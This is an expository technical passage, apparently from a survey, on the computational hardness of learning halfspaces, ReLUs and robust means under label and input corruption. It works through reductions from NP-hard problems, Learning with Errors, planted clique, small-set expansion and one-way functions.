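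The 2020 papers had much smaller exponents for ReLUs. The bound by Goel and colleagues translates into an exponent of order (1/ε)^(1/36) for the squared loss, which is 1.1 at ε = 0.01. Diakonikolas and colleagues did not calculate theirs, but it is about (1/ε)^(1/40). These results ruled out SQ algorithms that run in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε, but did not show how much time SQ algorithms need to reach a realistic accuracy.

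### Accepting a constant multiple of OPT

In all the hard cases for halfspaces, OPT is just below 1/2. If OPT is 0.49, a guarantee of 1.1·OPT allows an error of 0.539, and random guessing achieves 0.5. These cases are therefore an obstacle to a guarantee of (1 + μ)·OPT only if μ is below about 2ε. The hard cases for ReLUs have the same limitation, since a learner that always returns 0 has a loss only slightly above OPT.

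Polynomial-time algorithms solve the relaxed problem for both halfspaces and ReLUs under Gaussian inputs, with error O(OPT) + ε. The one-dimensional pattern helps explain why. The adversary had to flip 23.9 per cent of the labels to remove all their correlation with z, even though it chose the inputs that contribute most to that correlation, so some correlation remains if it flips fewer.

If a halfspace has t = 0 and the adversary flips 5 per cent of the labels, the learner can average the product of label and input over the sample. On clean data this average points along w and has length 0.80 (for w of length 1). The flips can move it by at most 0.23, so with enough data its direction is within about 17 degrees of w. A halfspace with this direction disagrees with the true one on at most 9.4 per cent of inputs. Starting from a rough halfspace like this, refitting in thin strips uses the anti-concentration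 of the Gaussian to reduce the error to O(OPT) + ε.

How much the relaxation hurts a defender depends on why OPT is large. If a halfspace is exactly right on clean data, OPT is at most η, or 0.05 in this example. A learner that achieves OPT + ε on the corrupted labels may still have an error of up to 2η + ε, just over 10 per cent, on the true labels. The simple average guarantees 9.4 per cent, so this defender loses nothing by giving up OPT + ε, but at η = 0.01 the average guarantees 2.3 per cent, slightly more than 2η. If the defender wants an error of about 6 per cent on the corrupted labels, μ = 0.2 is enough. The exponent of d in Daniely's algorithm is then a fixed power of 1/μ = 5, however small the remaining additive error.

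The relaxation is much less useful when no halfspace fits the clean data well. Suppose the best halfspace has an error of 20 per cent before the attack and 25 per cent after it. A guarantee of 2·OPT is worthless here because it allows an error of 50 per cent. To come within one percentage point of OPT, the defender needs μ = 0.04, and the exponent becomes a power of 25. Diakonikolas and colleagues argue that SQ algorithms cannot avoid such growth, since a much better dependence on μ would contradict their lower bound for OPT + ε.

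## Reductions from NP-hard and lattice problems to learning with corrupted labels

The statistical query (SQ) bounds for corrupted labels need no unproved assumption, but they do not cover algorithms that use single examples in ways that averages cannot reproduce. Reductions from other problems cover every algorithm, but their conclusions depend on the unproved assumption that those problems are hard. For halfspaces with corrupted labels, the known reductions start from NP-hard problems, random systems of constraints, and lattice problems, though some apply only to learners that return a halfspace.

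### Learners that must return a halfspace

A learner can always get half of its examples right by drawing any boundary and choosing the better of the two ways to label its sides. In *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006) proved that, for every constant δ > 0, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is correct on a fraction 1/2 + δ of the examples, even when some halfspace is correct on 1 − δ of them. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra proved this independently in the same year, and their version holds even if all inputs lie on the hypercube. Earlier results were much weaker. One of them, cited in *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017), ruled out only accuracies within a factor of 418/415 of the best, a difference of less than 1 per cent.

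Feldman and colleagues start from systems of linear equations. They combine equations repeatedly until it is hard to distinguish a system in which some solution satisfies nearly all equations from one in which every candidate violates nearly all of them by a clear margin. They then turn each equation a·w = b into two labelled examples. A halfspace with weights w gets the first right if a·w is above b minus the margin, and the second right if a·w is below b plus the margin. Weights that satisfy the equation therefore get both examples right, while weights that miss by more than the margin get exactly one right. If 99 per cent of the equations can hold together, some halfspace is correct on at least 99.5 per cent of the examples. If at most 1 per cent can hold together even to within the margin, no halfspace is correct on more than 50.5 per cent.

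The 2017 paper shows that the problem stays NP-hard even if the learner may return the sign of a polynomial of any constant degree. Polynomial regression of fixed degree therefore cannot solve it when the input distribution is arbitrary. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) proves that finding a halfspace slightly better than chance is NP-hard even when a simpler target, a conjunction, fits almost all the data.

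### Why NP-hardness does not cover other learners

In these reductions, the weights of the returned halfspace are a candidate solution to the equations. If the learner returns another kind of function, there are no such weights, and the function's accuracy does not show whether the equations have a solution. For instance, a lookup table of all the examples labels every one correctly whether or not a solution exists.

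A reduction that rules out every possible output needs a case in which no function can predict the labels better than chance. Labels that are fair coin tosses have this property, but nobody knows how to turn an NP-hard problem into examples whose labels are random exactly when no solution exists. Daniely (2015), in *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, regards the learner's freedom to return a function outside the class as the main obstacle to such reductions. Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, says there is also some evidence that the obstacle is inherent. Results that cover every output therefore rest on assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP.

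Feldman and colleagues derived one such result from cryptography. Anyone can encrypt in a public-key cryptosystem, so anyone can produce training data by encrypting random bits and using each encrypted message as an input and its bit as the label. A learner that predicted the labels of new messages would break the cryptosystem. In the lattice-based system of Miklós Ajtai and Cynthia Dwork, a majority vote over halfspaces can decrypt messages. At least one of these halfspaces must agree with the vote slightly more often than chance, so an agnostic learner for halfspaces would break the system. This argument works only when OPT is extremely close to 1/2, which leaves open whether learning is hard when a halfspace fits most of the data.

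### Random XOR constraints

Daniely closed this gap by assuming that a problem about random constraints is hard. There are r variables, each +1 or −1. A K-XOR constraint requires the product of K of these variables, some of them negated, to be +1. If there are many random constraints, every assignment satisfies only about half of them. The problem is to distinguish random constraints from constraints that are mostly satisfiable, meaning that some assignment satisfies, say, 99 per cent of them. If an assignment satisfies all the constraints, Gaussian elimination finds it, but if even the best assignment violates a constant fraction, the best known algorithms need about r^(K/2) constraints. Daniely assumes that the problem is hard when there are far fewer constraints than this.

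A simplified version of the reduction has three steps.

1. Treat each constraint as an input with label +1. For each one, toss a coin, and on heads negate one of its variables and change the label to −1. An assignment that satisfied 99 per cent of the constraints now predicts 99 per cent of the labels. If the constraints were random, the labels are now fair coin tosses.
2. Rewrite each constraint as a longer list of numbers, on which a halfspace can do almost as well as the best assignment.
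3. Run the learner and measure its error on the sample. If the error is clearly below 1/2, the constraints were not random.

Step 2 is needed because a product of K signs is far from a halfspace. But the product depends only on the sum of the signs, and for random signs the sum is rarely large. For K = 100, the sum lies between −22 and 22 about 98 per cent of the time, and that range contains only 23 possible values. A polynomial of degree 22 can match the product at all 23, whereas matching it everywhere takes degree 100. This polynomial becomes a halfspace if the new input lists all products of up to 22 of the original coordinates. The reduction first checks that small groups of variables occur together about as often as in random constraints, since otherwise the sums could be large too often.

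Step 3 works because an efficient learner can return only functions with fairly short descriptions. If the labels are random and the sample is much longer than these descriptions, almost certainly none of these functions fits the labels noticeably better than chance.

Under the full theorem, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error below 1/2 − 1/d^c, for any constant c, even if OPT is below an arbitrarily small constant and all inputs lie on the hypercube. The best efficient algorithms that Daniely cites beat chance only when OPT is at most about (log d)/d, which is 0.7 per cent for d = 1,000.

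Daniely supports the assumption with lower bounds for several restricted classes of algorithm, including SQ and sum-of-squares algorithms. In 2014, Daniely, Nati Linial and Shai Shalev-Shwartz based hardness results for learning on an earlier assumption of this type, a conjecture about general constraint problems, which Sarah Allen, Ryan O'Donnell and David Witmer refuted about a year later. The XOR assumption is more specific and better studied, but it is not backed by the hardness of a worst-case problem.

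### Learning with Errors

Lattice problems provide that backing through Learning with Errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The task in LWE is to recover a secret list of whole numbers modulo an integer q from random inputs and their noisy labels. Each label is the dot product of the input and the secret, plus a small random error, modulo q. For example, q could be 17 and the secret (5, 12, 3).

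| Input | Exact sum | Modulo 17 | Error | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 9, 16) | 176 | 6 | +1 | 7 |
| (11, 2, 7) | 100 | 15 | −1 | 14 |
| (8, 13, 1) | 199 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Gaussian elimination would recover the secret from these three equations if the labels had no errors. With the labels in the table, it returns (10, 7, 11), which is wrong in every coordinate even though no label is off by more than 1. More examples would determine the secret, and a computer could find it here by trying all 17³ = 4,913 candidates. With 500 coordinates, however, there are about 10^615 candidates, which is too many to try.

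The reductions to learning use the decision version, where the task is to distinguish such labels from uniformly random ones. Researchers usually assume that this takes more than 2^(d^β) steps for every β below 1, when q is at most a fixed power of d and the errors are of order √d.

A lattice is the set of all integer combinations of d given vectors. Regev proved that a fast LWE algorithm would give a fast quantum algorithm for approximating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in any lattice to within a factor polynomial in d. Chris Peikert later gave a version without quantum computation. Random instances of LWE are thus as hard as the worst case of this lattice problem. The fastest known algorithm for the lattice problem takes time exponential in d, but the problem is not known to be NP-hard.

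### Continuous Learning with Errors

Learning theorists often need Gaussian inputs, which LWE does not have. In 2021 Joan Bruna and co-authors introduced a continuous version of LWE with Gaussian inputs, and Aparna Gupte and co-authors then showed how to convert ordinary LWE samples into continuous ones.

The conversion first divides inputs and labels by q, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and adds a little noise to fill the gaps between multiples of 1/q. It then replaces each coordinate, such as 0.24, by one of the numbers −0.76, 0.24, 1.24 and so on, chosen with Gaussian weights. Because the secret consists of whole numbers, adding a whole number to a coordinate does not change the label modulo 1. After rescaling, the inputs x are almost exactly standard Gaussian, and the label is

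γ·(w·x) + a small error, modulo 1,

where w is a unit vector in the direction of the secret, and γ is proportional to the secret's length.

The inputs whose label is close to 0 lie in thin layers perpendicular to w, spaced 1/γ apart. With Tiegel's parameters and 100 coordinates, this distance is about 0.125 standard deviations. The inputs in these layers have a hidden-direction distribution, and because the layers are so close together, its low moments along w differ from a Gaussian's by less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. The small error in the labels gives the layers some thickness, which the problem needs to be hard, because lattice basis reduction can quickly find exactly flat layers. Some backdoors that are hard to find in a model's weights are also built from continuous LWE.

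### Corrupted labels with arbitrary inputs

Tiegel used these layers to prove that halfspaces are hard to learn with corrupted labels, even when the learner may return a hypothesis that is not a halfspace. The proof assigns the label +1 to inputs in the layers where the continuous label is near 0, and −1 to inputs in the layers halfway between, where it is near 1/2. A fast algorithm cannot distinguish these data from Gaussian inputs with random labels, so it cannot predict the labels better than chance.

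A polynomial in w·x that changes sign between neighbouring layers fits the labels well. If it covers all the layers within three standard deviations, it can be wrong only further out, on about 0.1 per cent of the data. Using all products of coordinates up to the polynomial's degree as features again turns the polynomial into a halfspace, in a much higher-dimensional space.

If a standard lattice problem is hard in the worst case, no polynomial-time learner can achieve an error below 1/2 − 1/poly(d) for every input distribution. This holds even when OPT is as small as exp(−log^(1−c) d) for some constant c between 0 and 1, a quantity that tends to 0 as d grows. This result is nearly the same as Daniely's, but it relies on a worst-case assumption that cryptographers have studied closely.

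An adversary who corrupts a tiny fraction of the labels can therefore make efficient learning useless in the worst case, even though one halfspace is correct on almost all the data. However, the inputs have to be very unusual. With 100 original coordinates, covering the layers out to three standard deviations takes a polynomial of degree 96, and adding the products puts the halfspace in more than 10^57 dimensions.

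### Corrupted labels with Gaussian inputs

Adding products of coordinates would make the inputs non-Gaussian, so for Gaussian inputs Tiegel uses continuous LWE directly. Diakonikolas and colleagues independently do the same in their 2023 paper. The reduction leaves each input unchanged and replaces continuous labels below 1/2 with +1 and all others with −1. If the continuous labels were uniformly random, so are the new ones. Otherwise, the new labels form alternating bands along w, each half as wide as the distance T = 1/γ between layers.

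The halfspace that labels x by the sign of w·x does slightly better than chance on these bands. Moving outward from 0 on the positive side, the bands alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1. Because the Gaussian density falls with distance from 0, each +1 band holds a little more probability than the −1 band after it. On the negative side, the bands alternate starting with −1, so the −1 bands hold more. If the errors in the continuous labels are negligible, this halfspace has an error of about 1/2 − 0.1·T, which is 0.4875 for T = 0.125. A learner with an excess error below 0.0125 would beat chance and show that the labels were not coin tosses.

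With Tiegel's parameters, T is of order 1/√d, so the reduction directly covers only an excess error ε of that order. At this ε, learning takes about 2^(d^(1−β)) steps for any β > 0. In terms of ε, the running time is d to a power of order 1/(ε^(2−β)·log(1/ε)). Tiegel also proves a bound for signs of degree-q polynomials, in which the numerator of the exponent becomes q^(2−β). The best algorithm known at the time had the exponent q²/ε⁴, larger by a factor of about 1/ε².

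Covering larger values of ε requires wider bands, which require a shorter secret. Diakonikolas and colleagues start from Gupte and co-authors' version of LWE, in which the secret has only k nonzero entries, each +1 or −1. Trying all such secrets takes about d^k steps, and under the LWE assumption every algorithm needs at least about d^(k^β) steps, for any β below 1. In the earlier conversion to continuous LWE, the secret's length grew with the number of samples. Diakonikolas and colleagues removed this dependence, which brings T to order 1/√(k log d).

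### The exponents for halfspaces and ReLUs

With ε proportional to T, the number k is of order 1/(ε² log d). The theorem for halfspaces is that, for every constant α below 2, learning to error OPT + ε takes time at least

d^Ω((1/(ε√log d))^α).

The theorem requires ε to shrink slightly faster than 1/√log d as d grows. When ε is below about 1/√d, the bound is 2^(d^0.99), close to the running time of exhaustive search.

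The exponent in the SQ bound is 1/ε², without the log d. For a million coordinates, log d is 13.8. If all constants are 1 and α is at its limit of 2, the LWE exponent is 7 at ε = 0.1 and 724 at ε = 0.01, while the SQ exponents are 100 and 10,000. The difference matters less as ε shrinks, and the two exponents nearly agree if ε is a fixed negative power of d.

If ε stays fixed while d grows, the LWE theorem gives no bound. Polynomial regression already runs in time d^O(1/ε²), which is polynomial in d for fixed ε, so no theorem could rule out polynomial time. The SQ bound still implies that an exponent of order 1/ε² is necessary, but only for SQ algorithms. A non-SQ algorithm that came within one percentage point of OPT in time d³ would not contradict the LWE assumption.

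For ReLU regression, Diakonikolas and colleagues use the same bands with labels +1 and −1. The correlation of a ReLU with the bands is only of order T², compared with T for a halfspace. Scaling the ReLU down to fit the labels reduces the squared loss by the square of this correlation. The resulting lower bound on the time is

d^Ω((1/(ε log² d))^α)

for every constant α below 1/2, where ε is the excess squared loss and has to shrink slightly faster than 1/log² d. Apart from the logarithms, the exponent approaches 1/√ε, compared with 1/ε in the general SQ bound. The SQ proof gets its larger exponent by allowing labels as large as 1/ε.

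According to earlier work cited by Diakonikolas and colleagues, ReLU regression with corrupted labels is hard when the inputs have an arbitrary distribution, even if the learner only has to meet a much weaker guarantee than OPT + ε. If some ReLU fits the labels exactly, efficient algorithms can find it.

### Halfspaces through the origin

The 2023 proof uses two halfspaces that face in opposite directions and overlap in a strip inside one +1 band. Outside the strip exactly one is correct, and inside it both are almost always correct, so their errors add up to less than 1 and at least one beats chance. Since neither boundary passes through the origin, the proof left open whether learning is easier when the learner competes only with halfspaces through the origin.

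Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, showed that it is not, with the same exponent and range of ε. They write the alternating bands as a sum of sine waves and directly calculate the advantage of the halfspace through the origin. Tiegel's proof had already used this halfspace, but only for ε of order 1/√d. Huang and Juba state their theorem for learners that return a halfspace through the origin, but the argument covers every output, because the labels in the comparison case are coin tosses that no function can predict.

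Polynomial-time algorithms are known only for constant ε, and the lower bound rules them out when ε is at most 1/log^(1/2+c) d, for any c > 0. Between these two cases, for example when ε is 1/log log d, the LWE assumption does not settle whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

### Bounds from noisy parities

Other bounds for particular input distributions rely on the hardness of learning parity with noise, which is LWE modulo 2. For inputs uniform on the hypercube, Kalai and co-authors showed in 2008 that an agnostic learner for halfspaces running in time d^O(1/ε^(2−β)), for some β > 0, would solve noisy parity in about 2^O(d^(1−β/2)) steps. For Gaussian inputs, *Embedding Hard Learning Problems into Gaussian Space* (Klivans and Kothari, 2014) proves a lower bound of order log(1/ε) on the exponent of d, assuming that parities of a few coordinates are hard to learn with noise. Tiegel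 considers parity problems a weaker foundation than LWE because the known reductions from worst-case lattice problems to LWE do not extend to modulus 2.

Tiegel points out that OPT is just below 1/2 in every known hard case for Gaussian inputs, including those behind the SQ bounds. But for arbitrary inputs, Daniely and Tiegel both prove hardness when OPT is small.

### Massart noise

In the Massart noise model, an adversary chooses the probability that each label flips. This probability may depend on the input but cannot exceed a bound η < 1/2. Under this restriction, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn halfspaces to error η + ε for every input distribution. However, OPT may be much smaller than η, because the adversary can leave most labels unchanged.

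*Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under the LWE assumption, no polynomial-time learner can reduce the error below a constant times η. This holds even if OPT is 2^(−log^c d), for any constant c between 0 and 1. The proof again hides layers in a secret direction and relies on an unusual input distribution. The constant is unspecified, so an efficient learner with error η/10, for example, may still exist.

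The table lists the main results for halfspaces, then the one for ReLUs. Here δ and c are positive constants, and c may differ between rows.

| Input distribution | Output allowed | Assumption | What is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Halfspace, or sign of a polynomial of constant degree | P ≠ NP | Accuracy of 1/2 + δ in polynomial time, even if OPT ≤ δ |
| Arbitrary on the hypercube | Any | Random XOR constraints are hard to tell from nearly satisfiable ones | Error below 1/2 − 1/d^c in polynomial time, even if OPT ≤ δ |
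| Arbitrary | Any | Worst-case lattice problems are hard | Error below 1/2 − 1/poly(d) in polynomial time, even if OPT = exp(−log^(1−c) d) |
| Arbitrary, with Massart noise | Any | LWE is hard | Error below a constant times η in polynomial time, even if OPT is far smaller |
| Uniform on the hypercube | Any | Parity with noise is hard | Error OPT + ε in time d^O(1/ε^(2−c)) |
| Gaussian | Any | LWE is hard | Error OPT + ε in time below d^Ω((1/(ε√log d))^α), for α < 2 |
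| Gaussian, ReLU regression | Any | LWE is hard | Squared loss OPT + ε in time below d^Ω((1/(ε log² d))^α), for α < 1/2 |

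## Reductions for data whose inputs are corrupted too

The lattice and XOR reductions leave the inputs clean and make the labels hard to predict. They do not cover tasks without labels, such as estimating a mean, and they do not show what an adversary gains by choosing which examples to corrupt. Researchers have studied these questions using three other assumptions: that planted cliques are hard to find, that small isolated groups of vertices in a graph are hard to detect, and that one-way functions exist.

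### Planted clique

The planted clique problem starts with a random graph on M vertices in which a fair coin decides whether each pair is connected. Somebody may then have picked K vertices at random and connected all of them to each other, and the task is to tell whether this happened. With M = 10,000, the largest clique that arises by chance has about 21 vertices, so a search over all sets of 22 vertices, of which there are about 10^67, would detect a planted clique of 50. In general, the running time of this search is M raised to a power that grows like log M, so it is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

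Known polynomial-time algorithms succeed only when K is at least of order √M, which is 100 in this example. Even counting edges begins to work at that size. A clique of 200 adds about 10,000 edges and a clique of 50 adds only about 600, while the total number of edges varies by chance by about 3,500. The planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds when K grows more slowly than √M.

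This is a standard assumption in statistics, but unlike Learning with Errors (LWE), it isn't supported by worst-case hardness results. *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (Brennan and Bresler, 2020) lists spectral methods, message passing and semidefinite programming among the approaches that fail below √M. Lower bounds for statistical query (SQ) and sum-of-squares algorithms also extend up to √M.

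The best-known application is sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). The data are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is 1 + θ. The learner has to find that direction, which involves only k of the d coordinates. With unlimited time this takes about k log d/θ² samples, while known fast algorithms need about k²/θ² when k is well below √d. In 2013 Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet derived a gap of this kind from the planted clique conjecture for a variant whose distribution is less fully specified, and later papers extended it to Gaussian data.

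The two problems are similar in form because a clique is a block of ones in the table of a graph's connections, and a sparse direction creates a block of raised entries in the covariance matrix. According to the survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), reductions from the standard conjecture are somewhat limited to problems that resemble planted clique in this way.

### Turning a clique into corrupted data

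In robust sparse mean estimation, where the clean mean has k nonzero coordinates, the gap between fast and slow algorithms comes entirely from the corruption. The hidden clique therefore has to determine which samples are corrupted. Brennan and Bresler point out that if a reduction turned the graph into clean samples and then added the corrupted ones itself, whoever ran it would know which samples were corrupted and could tell the learner, making the problem easy. Such a reduction would not prove that the problem is hard.

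Brennan and Bresler achieve this with a variant of planted clique that reveals a little information about the clique's location. The graph is bipartite, meaning that its vertices form two sides with edges only between them. One side is divided into known groups of equal size, and the clique contains exactly one vertex from each group.

1. Write the graph as a table of zeros and ones in which the columns come in groups. If there is a clique, k of the rows have a 1 in the same column of every group, and all other entries are fair coin tosses.
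2. Turn each entry into a Gaussian number with variance 1. The mean is 0 for a coin toss and slightly positive for an entry in the clique. A randomised rule can do this without knowing which entries belong to the clique.
3. Within each row and group, multiply the numbers by a fixed matrix that acts as a rotation. Independent Gaussian noise stays independent under a rotation, but the mean of the clique entry spreads over the whole group in a pattern that depends on its position.
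4. Choose the matrix so that every pattern has a small positive value in a fraction 1 − η of the places and a larger negative value in the rest, with a total of 0.
5. Read each column as one sample. The k clique rows all follow the same pattern, so a fraction 1 − η of the samples have a small positive mean on those k coordinates and the others have a large negative mean there.

All samples come from a standard Gaussian if there is no clique, but with a clique they look like data whose sparse mean an adversary has cancelled, as in the earlier example with a true mean of 0.05 and planted points at −0.45. A good enough robust learner therefore detects the clique, because it returns a mean near 0 in the first case and a clearly nonzero mean in the second.

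Step 3 works because each group contains exactly one clique column, so the variant must reveal the groups. Knowing the groups provides fairly little information about the clique. In an ordinary graph with 10,000 vertices, specifying a clique of 50 vertices takes about 450 bits, or about 382 bits if the groups are known.

The leaky version is less standard than planted clique. Brennan and Bresler show that low-degree tests fail on it, give SQ lower bounds for some of its forms, and observe that spectral algorithms consistently stop working at the conjectured threshold. But they know of no reduction from the ordinary planted clique conjecture. For LWE, by contrast, cryptographers have proved that the problem remains hard when some information about the secret leaks.

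### The sample bound for sparse means

If the leaky problem is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the sparse mean to within a distance ρ from fewer than about

k²η²/ρ⁴

samples, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem requires k to be well below √d and η to be below 1/2, and it holds under Huber contamination. For a target error ρ near η, the formula becomes k²/η², which matches the known fast algorithms up to logarithms.

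The connection with sparse PCA explains the formula. If the true mean has length ρ and the planted points cancel it, those points raise the variance in the mean's direction by about ρ²/η. A fast algorithm needs about k²/θ² samples to find a sparse direction with extra variance θ, and setting θ to ρ²/η gives the bound.

The SQ bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues also approaches k² samples, but only for a fixed target error and an η that shrinks as k grows. The clique-based bound covers many combinations of k, η and ρ. If we ignore constants and logarithmic factors in the clique-based bound, then for k = 100, d = 1,000,000, η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1 it gives a million samples, compared with 138,000 for an algorithm with unlimited time. For ρ = 0.5 it gives only 1,600, fewer than the 5,500 that every algorithm needs, so at this problem size the theorem is informative only for small target errors.

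The reduction covers every polynomial-time algorithm but is less informative about slower ones, because exhaustive search for a clique takes only slightly more than polynomial time. The SQ bound, by contrast, also excludes much slower SQ algorithms. Brennan and Bresler note that their reductions also work, with a small loss, if a group of vertices with slightly more connections than average replaces the clique. That problem may take much longer to solve than planted clique.

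### Small-set expansion

For Gaussian data with known covariance, computational hardness can increase the error of the estimated mean by at most a factor of √log(1/η). The gap can be larger when the learner knows less about the clean distribution. If it knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the best possible error is of order √η, and fast algorithms achieve it. If the p-th moment is also bounded for some p above 2, a learner with unlimited time can reduce the error to order η^(1−1/p).

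Suppose the adversary places an η fraction of the data at distance D in one direction. This moves the mean by ηD and adds ηD^p to the p-th moment, so D can be at most about η^(−1/p) before the moment becomes suspiciously large. The resulting error in the mean is at most about η^(1−1/p). At η = 0.01, this is 0.1 with bounded variance and 0.03 with a bounded fourth moment.

Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe the natural algorithm, which runs the filter with p-th powers instead of squares. The filter must then find the direction in which the average p-th power of the distance from the current estimate is largest. For p above 2, this is hard in the worst case, based on evidence from a problem about graphs.

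The expansion of a set of vertices is the probability that one random step from a random member leaves the set. Suppose that in a network of a million people, either every group of 10,000 has nearly all its connections to outsiders, or some group of 10,000 has nearly all its connections among its own members. The small-set expansion hypothesis, which Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer proposed in 2010, is that it is NP-hard to distinguish these two kinds of network. Formally, for every constant c > 0 there is a fraction η such that it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs in which every set containing a fraction η of the vertices has expansion at least 1 − c from graphs in which some such set has expansion at most c.

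This hypothesis is widely used, but it is more speculative than P ≠ NP, because the NP-hardness is itself a conjecture. Hopkins and Li (2019) point out in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* that researchers use two versions interchangeably, one about sets of exactly the given size and one about sets of at most that size. They know of no proof that either version implies the other, and their own results don't all need the same version.

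### From graphs to moments

The reduction represents each vertex as a point whose coordinates come from the eigenvectors of the graph's random-walk matrix with eigenvalue at least 1/2. The coordinates are scaled so that the average squared coordinate is 1 in every direction.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the vertices have nearly all their connections among themselves. Their points then lie, on average, about 10 from the origin in a common direction. They account for nearly all of the average square in that direction, since 0.01 × 10² = 1, so a filter based on variance would not detect them. But the fourth moment is at least about 0.01 × 10⁴ = 100, compared with 3 for a standard Gaussian. If instead every small set of vertices expands, the fourth moment stays below a fixed constant in every direction. A fast algorithm that bounds the largest fourth moment to within a constant factor would therefore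 solve the expansion problem, as Boaz Barak and co-authors proved in 2012.

Hopkins and Li simplified that proof and strengthened the result in two ways:

- The problem remains hard even if, in the case without a bad direction, all moments up to any fixed order grow no faster than a Gaussian's. To get such data from the graph, they add a smoothing step that averages out extreme values.
- It also remains hard if the algorithm only has to check resilience, which is the property that deleting any η fraction of the data moves the mean by at most a given distance. For small enough constants s, checking whether that distance is at most s√η or more than 0.4√η would solve the expansion problem.

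Both results apply to subroutines of known algorithms. If the hypothesis is true, these natural approaches to improving on √η would fail in the worst case. The results do not rule out an algorithm that estimates the mean without checking moments or resilience.

### A direct reduction to the mean

Hopkins and Li also give a reduction that covers every polynomial-time estimator for resilient data, but it needs a stronger assumption. Their *unique* small-set expansion hypothesis is that the graph problem remains NP-hard even if there is at most one bad set, meaning that every set of the same size disjoint from it expands well.

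The reduction treats points in the bad set as contamination. Uniqueness ensures that the remaining points are resilient and so qualify as clean data. With η = 0.01, the bad points are about 10 from the origin and move the overall average by about 0.1, which is √η. If there is no bad set, the whole sample is clean, so the clean mean equals the overall average. An estimator with error well below √η would therefore reveal which kind of graph produced the data.

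Hopkins and Li had not seen this hypothesis in earlier work and knew of no algorithm that could refute it. They present the result as at least a barrier to improving existing algorithms and leave open whether the ordinary hypothesis is enough. The University of Washington's *Lecture 18* (2025) still lists worst-case hardness of robust mean estimation with bounded higher moments as an open problem.

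SQ lower bounds cannot fill this gap because, for every fixed p, a simple SQ algorithm estimates the mean with the optimal error η^(1−1/p) using a polynomial number of queries. The only known way to process the answers takes exponential time, which the SQ model does not count. Small-set expansion can therefore provide evidence of a kind of hardness that SQ lower bounds do not measure.

Moritz Hardt and Ankur Moitra used the same hypothesis in 2013 to show that it is hard to tell whether a low-dimensional subspace contains a given fraction of the data. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (2025) extends this result to finding a small ellipsoid that covers most of the points. The clean data in Hardt and Moitra's construction are extremely stretched in some directions, whereas Hopkins and Li's have variance near 1 and well-behaved moments.

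### Data with Gaussian-like tails

The hard distributions that Hopkins and Li built have well-behaved moments only up to some fixed order. A distribution is sub-Gaussian if its tails in every direction fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's, which limits its moments of every order. Until 2024, the best error that fast algorithms could guarantee for all sub-Gaussian distributions was of order √η, and many researchers suspected that some were as hard as Hopkins and Li's.

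Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, showed that this was wrong by proving that every sub-Gaussian distribution has short certificates for its moment bounds. Such a certificate is a formula for the bound minus the moment as a sum of squares, which shows that the difference is never negative. A fast algorithm can search for one. With these certificates, a polynomial-time algorithm can reach error of order η^(1−1/p) for any fixed p, although the exponent of its running time grows with p. SQ lower bounds suggest that some growth of this kind is unavoidable.

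The two results are compatible because a limit on the first hundred moments is much weaker than a limit on all of them. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that moments up to an order slightly above d are enough for their theorem. A fast algorithm can do much better than √η if the clean data has sub-Gaussian tails in every direction, but no known fast algorithm can if the defender knows only that a few moments are bounded. Work on the underlying maximisation problem continues, for example in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the $2 \rightarrow q$ Norm, and Applications* (2026). A fast approximation to within a constant factor would refute the small-set expansion hypothesis unless P equals NP.

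### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. The existence of one-way functions is arguably the weakest assumption in cryptography, and the hardness of LWE implies it. Cryptographers can construct a large family of pseudorandom functions from any one-way function. A short secret key selects one function from the family, and no polynomial-time algorithm that can look up the function's values can distinguish it from a function whose values are all fair coin tosses. A polynomial-time learner without the key therefore cannot predict the values at new inputs noticeably better than chance.

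Blanc and colleagues use pseudorandom functions to compare malicious noise, where the adversary may replace a random subset of the examples, with bounded contamination, where the adversary chooses which examples to replace. How much the adversary's ability to choose hurts an efficient learner depends on whether the input distribution is fixed.

### When the learner must handle every input distribution

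If an efficient algorithm learns a class under malicious noise for every input distribution, then an efficient algorithm also learns it under bounded contamination at the same noise rate η. An error of e under malicious noise becomes at most 1.01·(e(1 − η) + η) under bounded contamination. For hypotheses that give each input one fixed label, the best possible error under malicious noise at η = 0.05 is 5.3 per cent, which gives a bound of 10.1 per cent under bounded contamination, close to the unavoidable error of 2η, or 10 per cent.

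The proof uses the fact that deleting clean examples has the same effect as changing the input distribution. If the adversary removes every copy of some input x\*, the remaining clean data look like a sample from a distribution in which x\* never occurs. The learner works for that distribution too, but on the original distribution its output can be wrong on the removed part, which has probability at most η.

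This argument covers an adversary who commits to a strategy before the sample is drawn. To handle one who sees the sample first, Blanc and colleagues use Blanc and Valiant's equivalence between the two kinds of adversary. The learner collects a much larger sample and trains on a random subset, so the adversary cannot know which points the learner will use. The larger sample is polynomial in size but impractical. For a learner that needs 1,000 examples with 100 yes-or-no attributes, the bound, ignoring constants, is about 5 × 10^19 examples if the failure probability may rise by 0.1.

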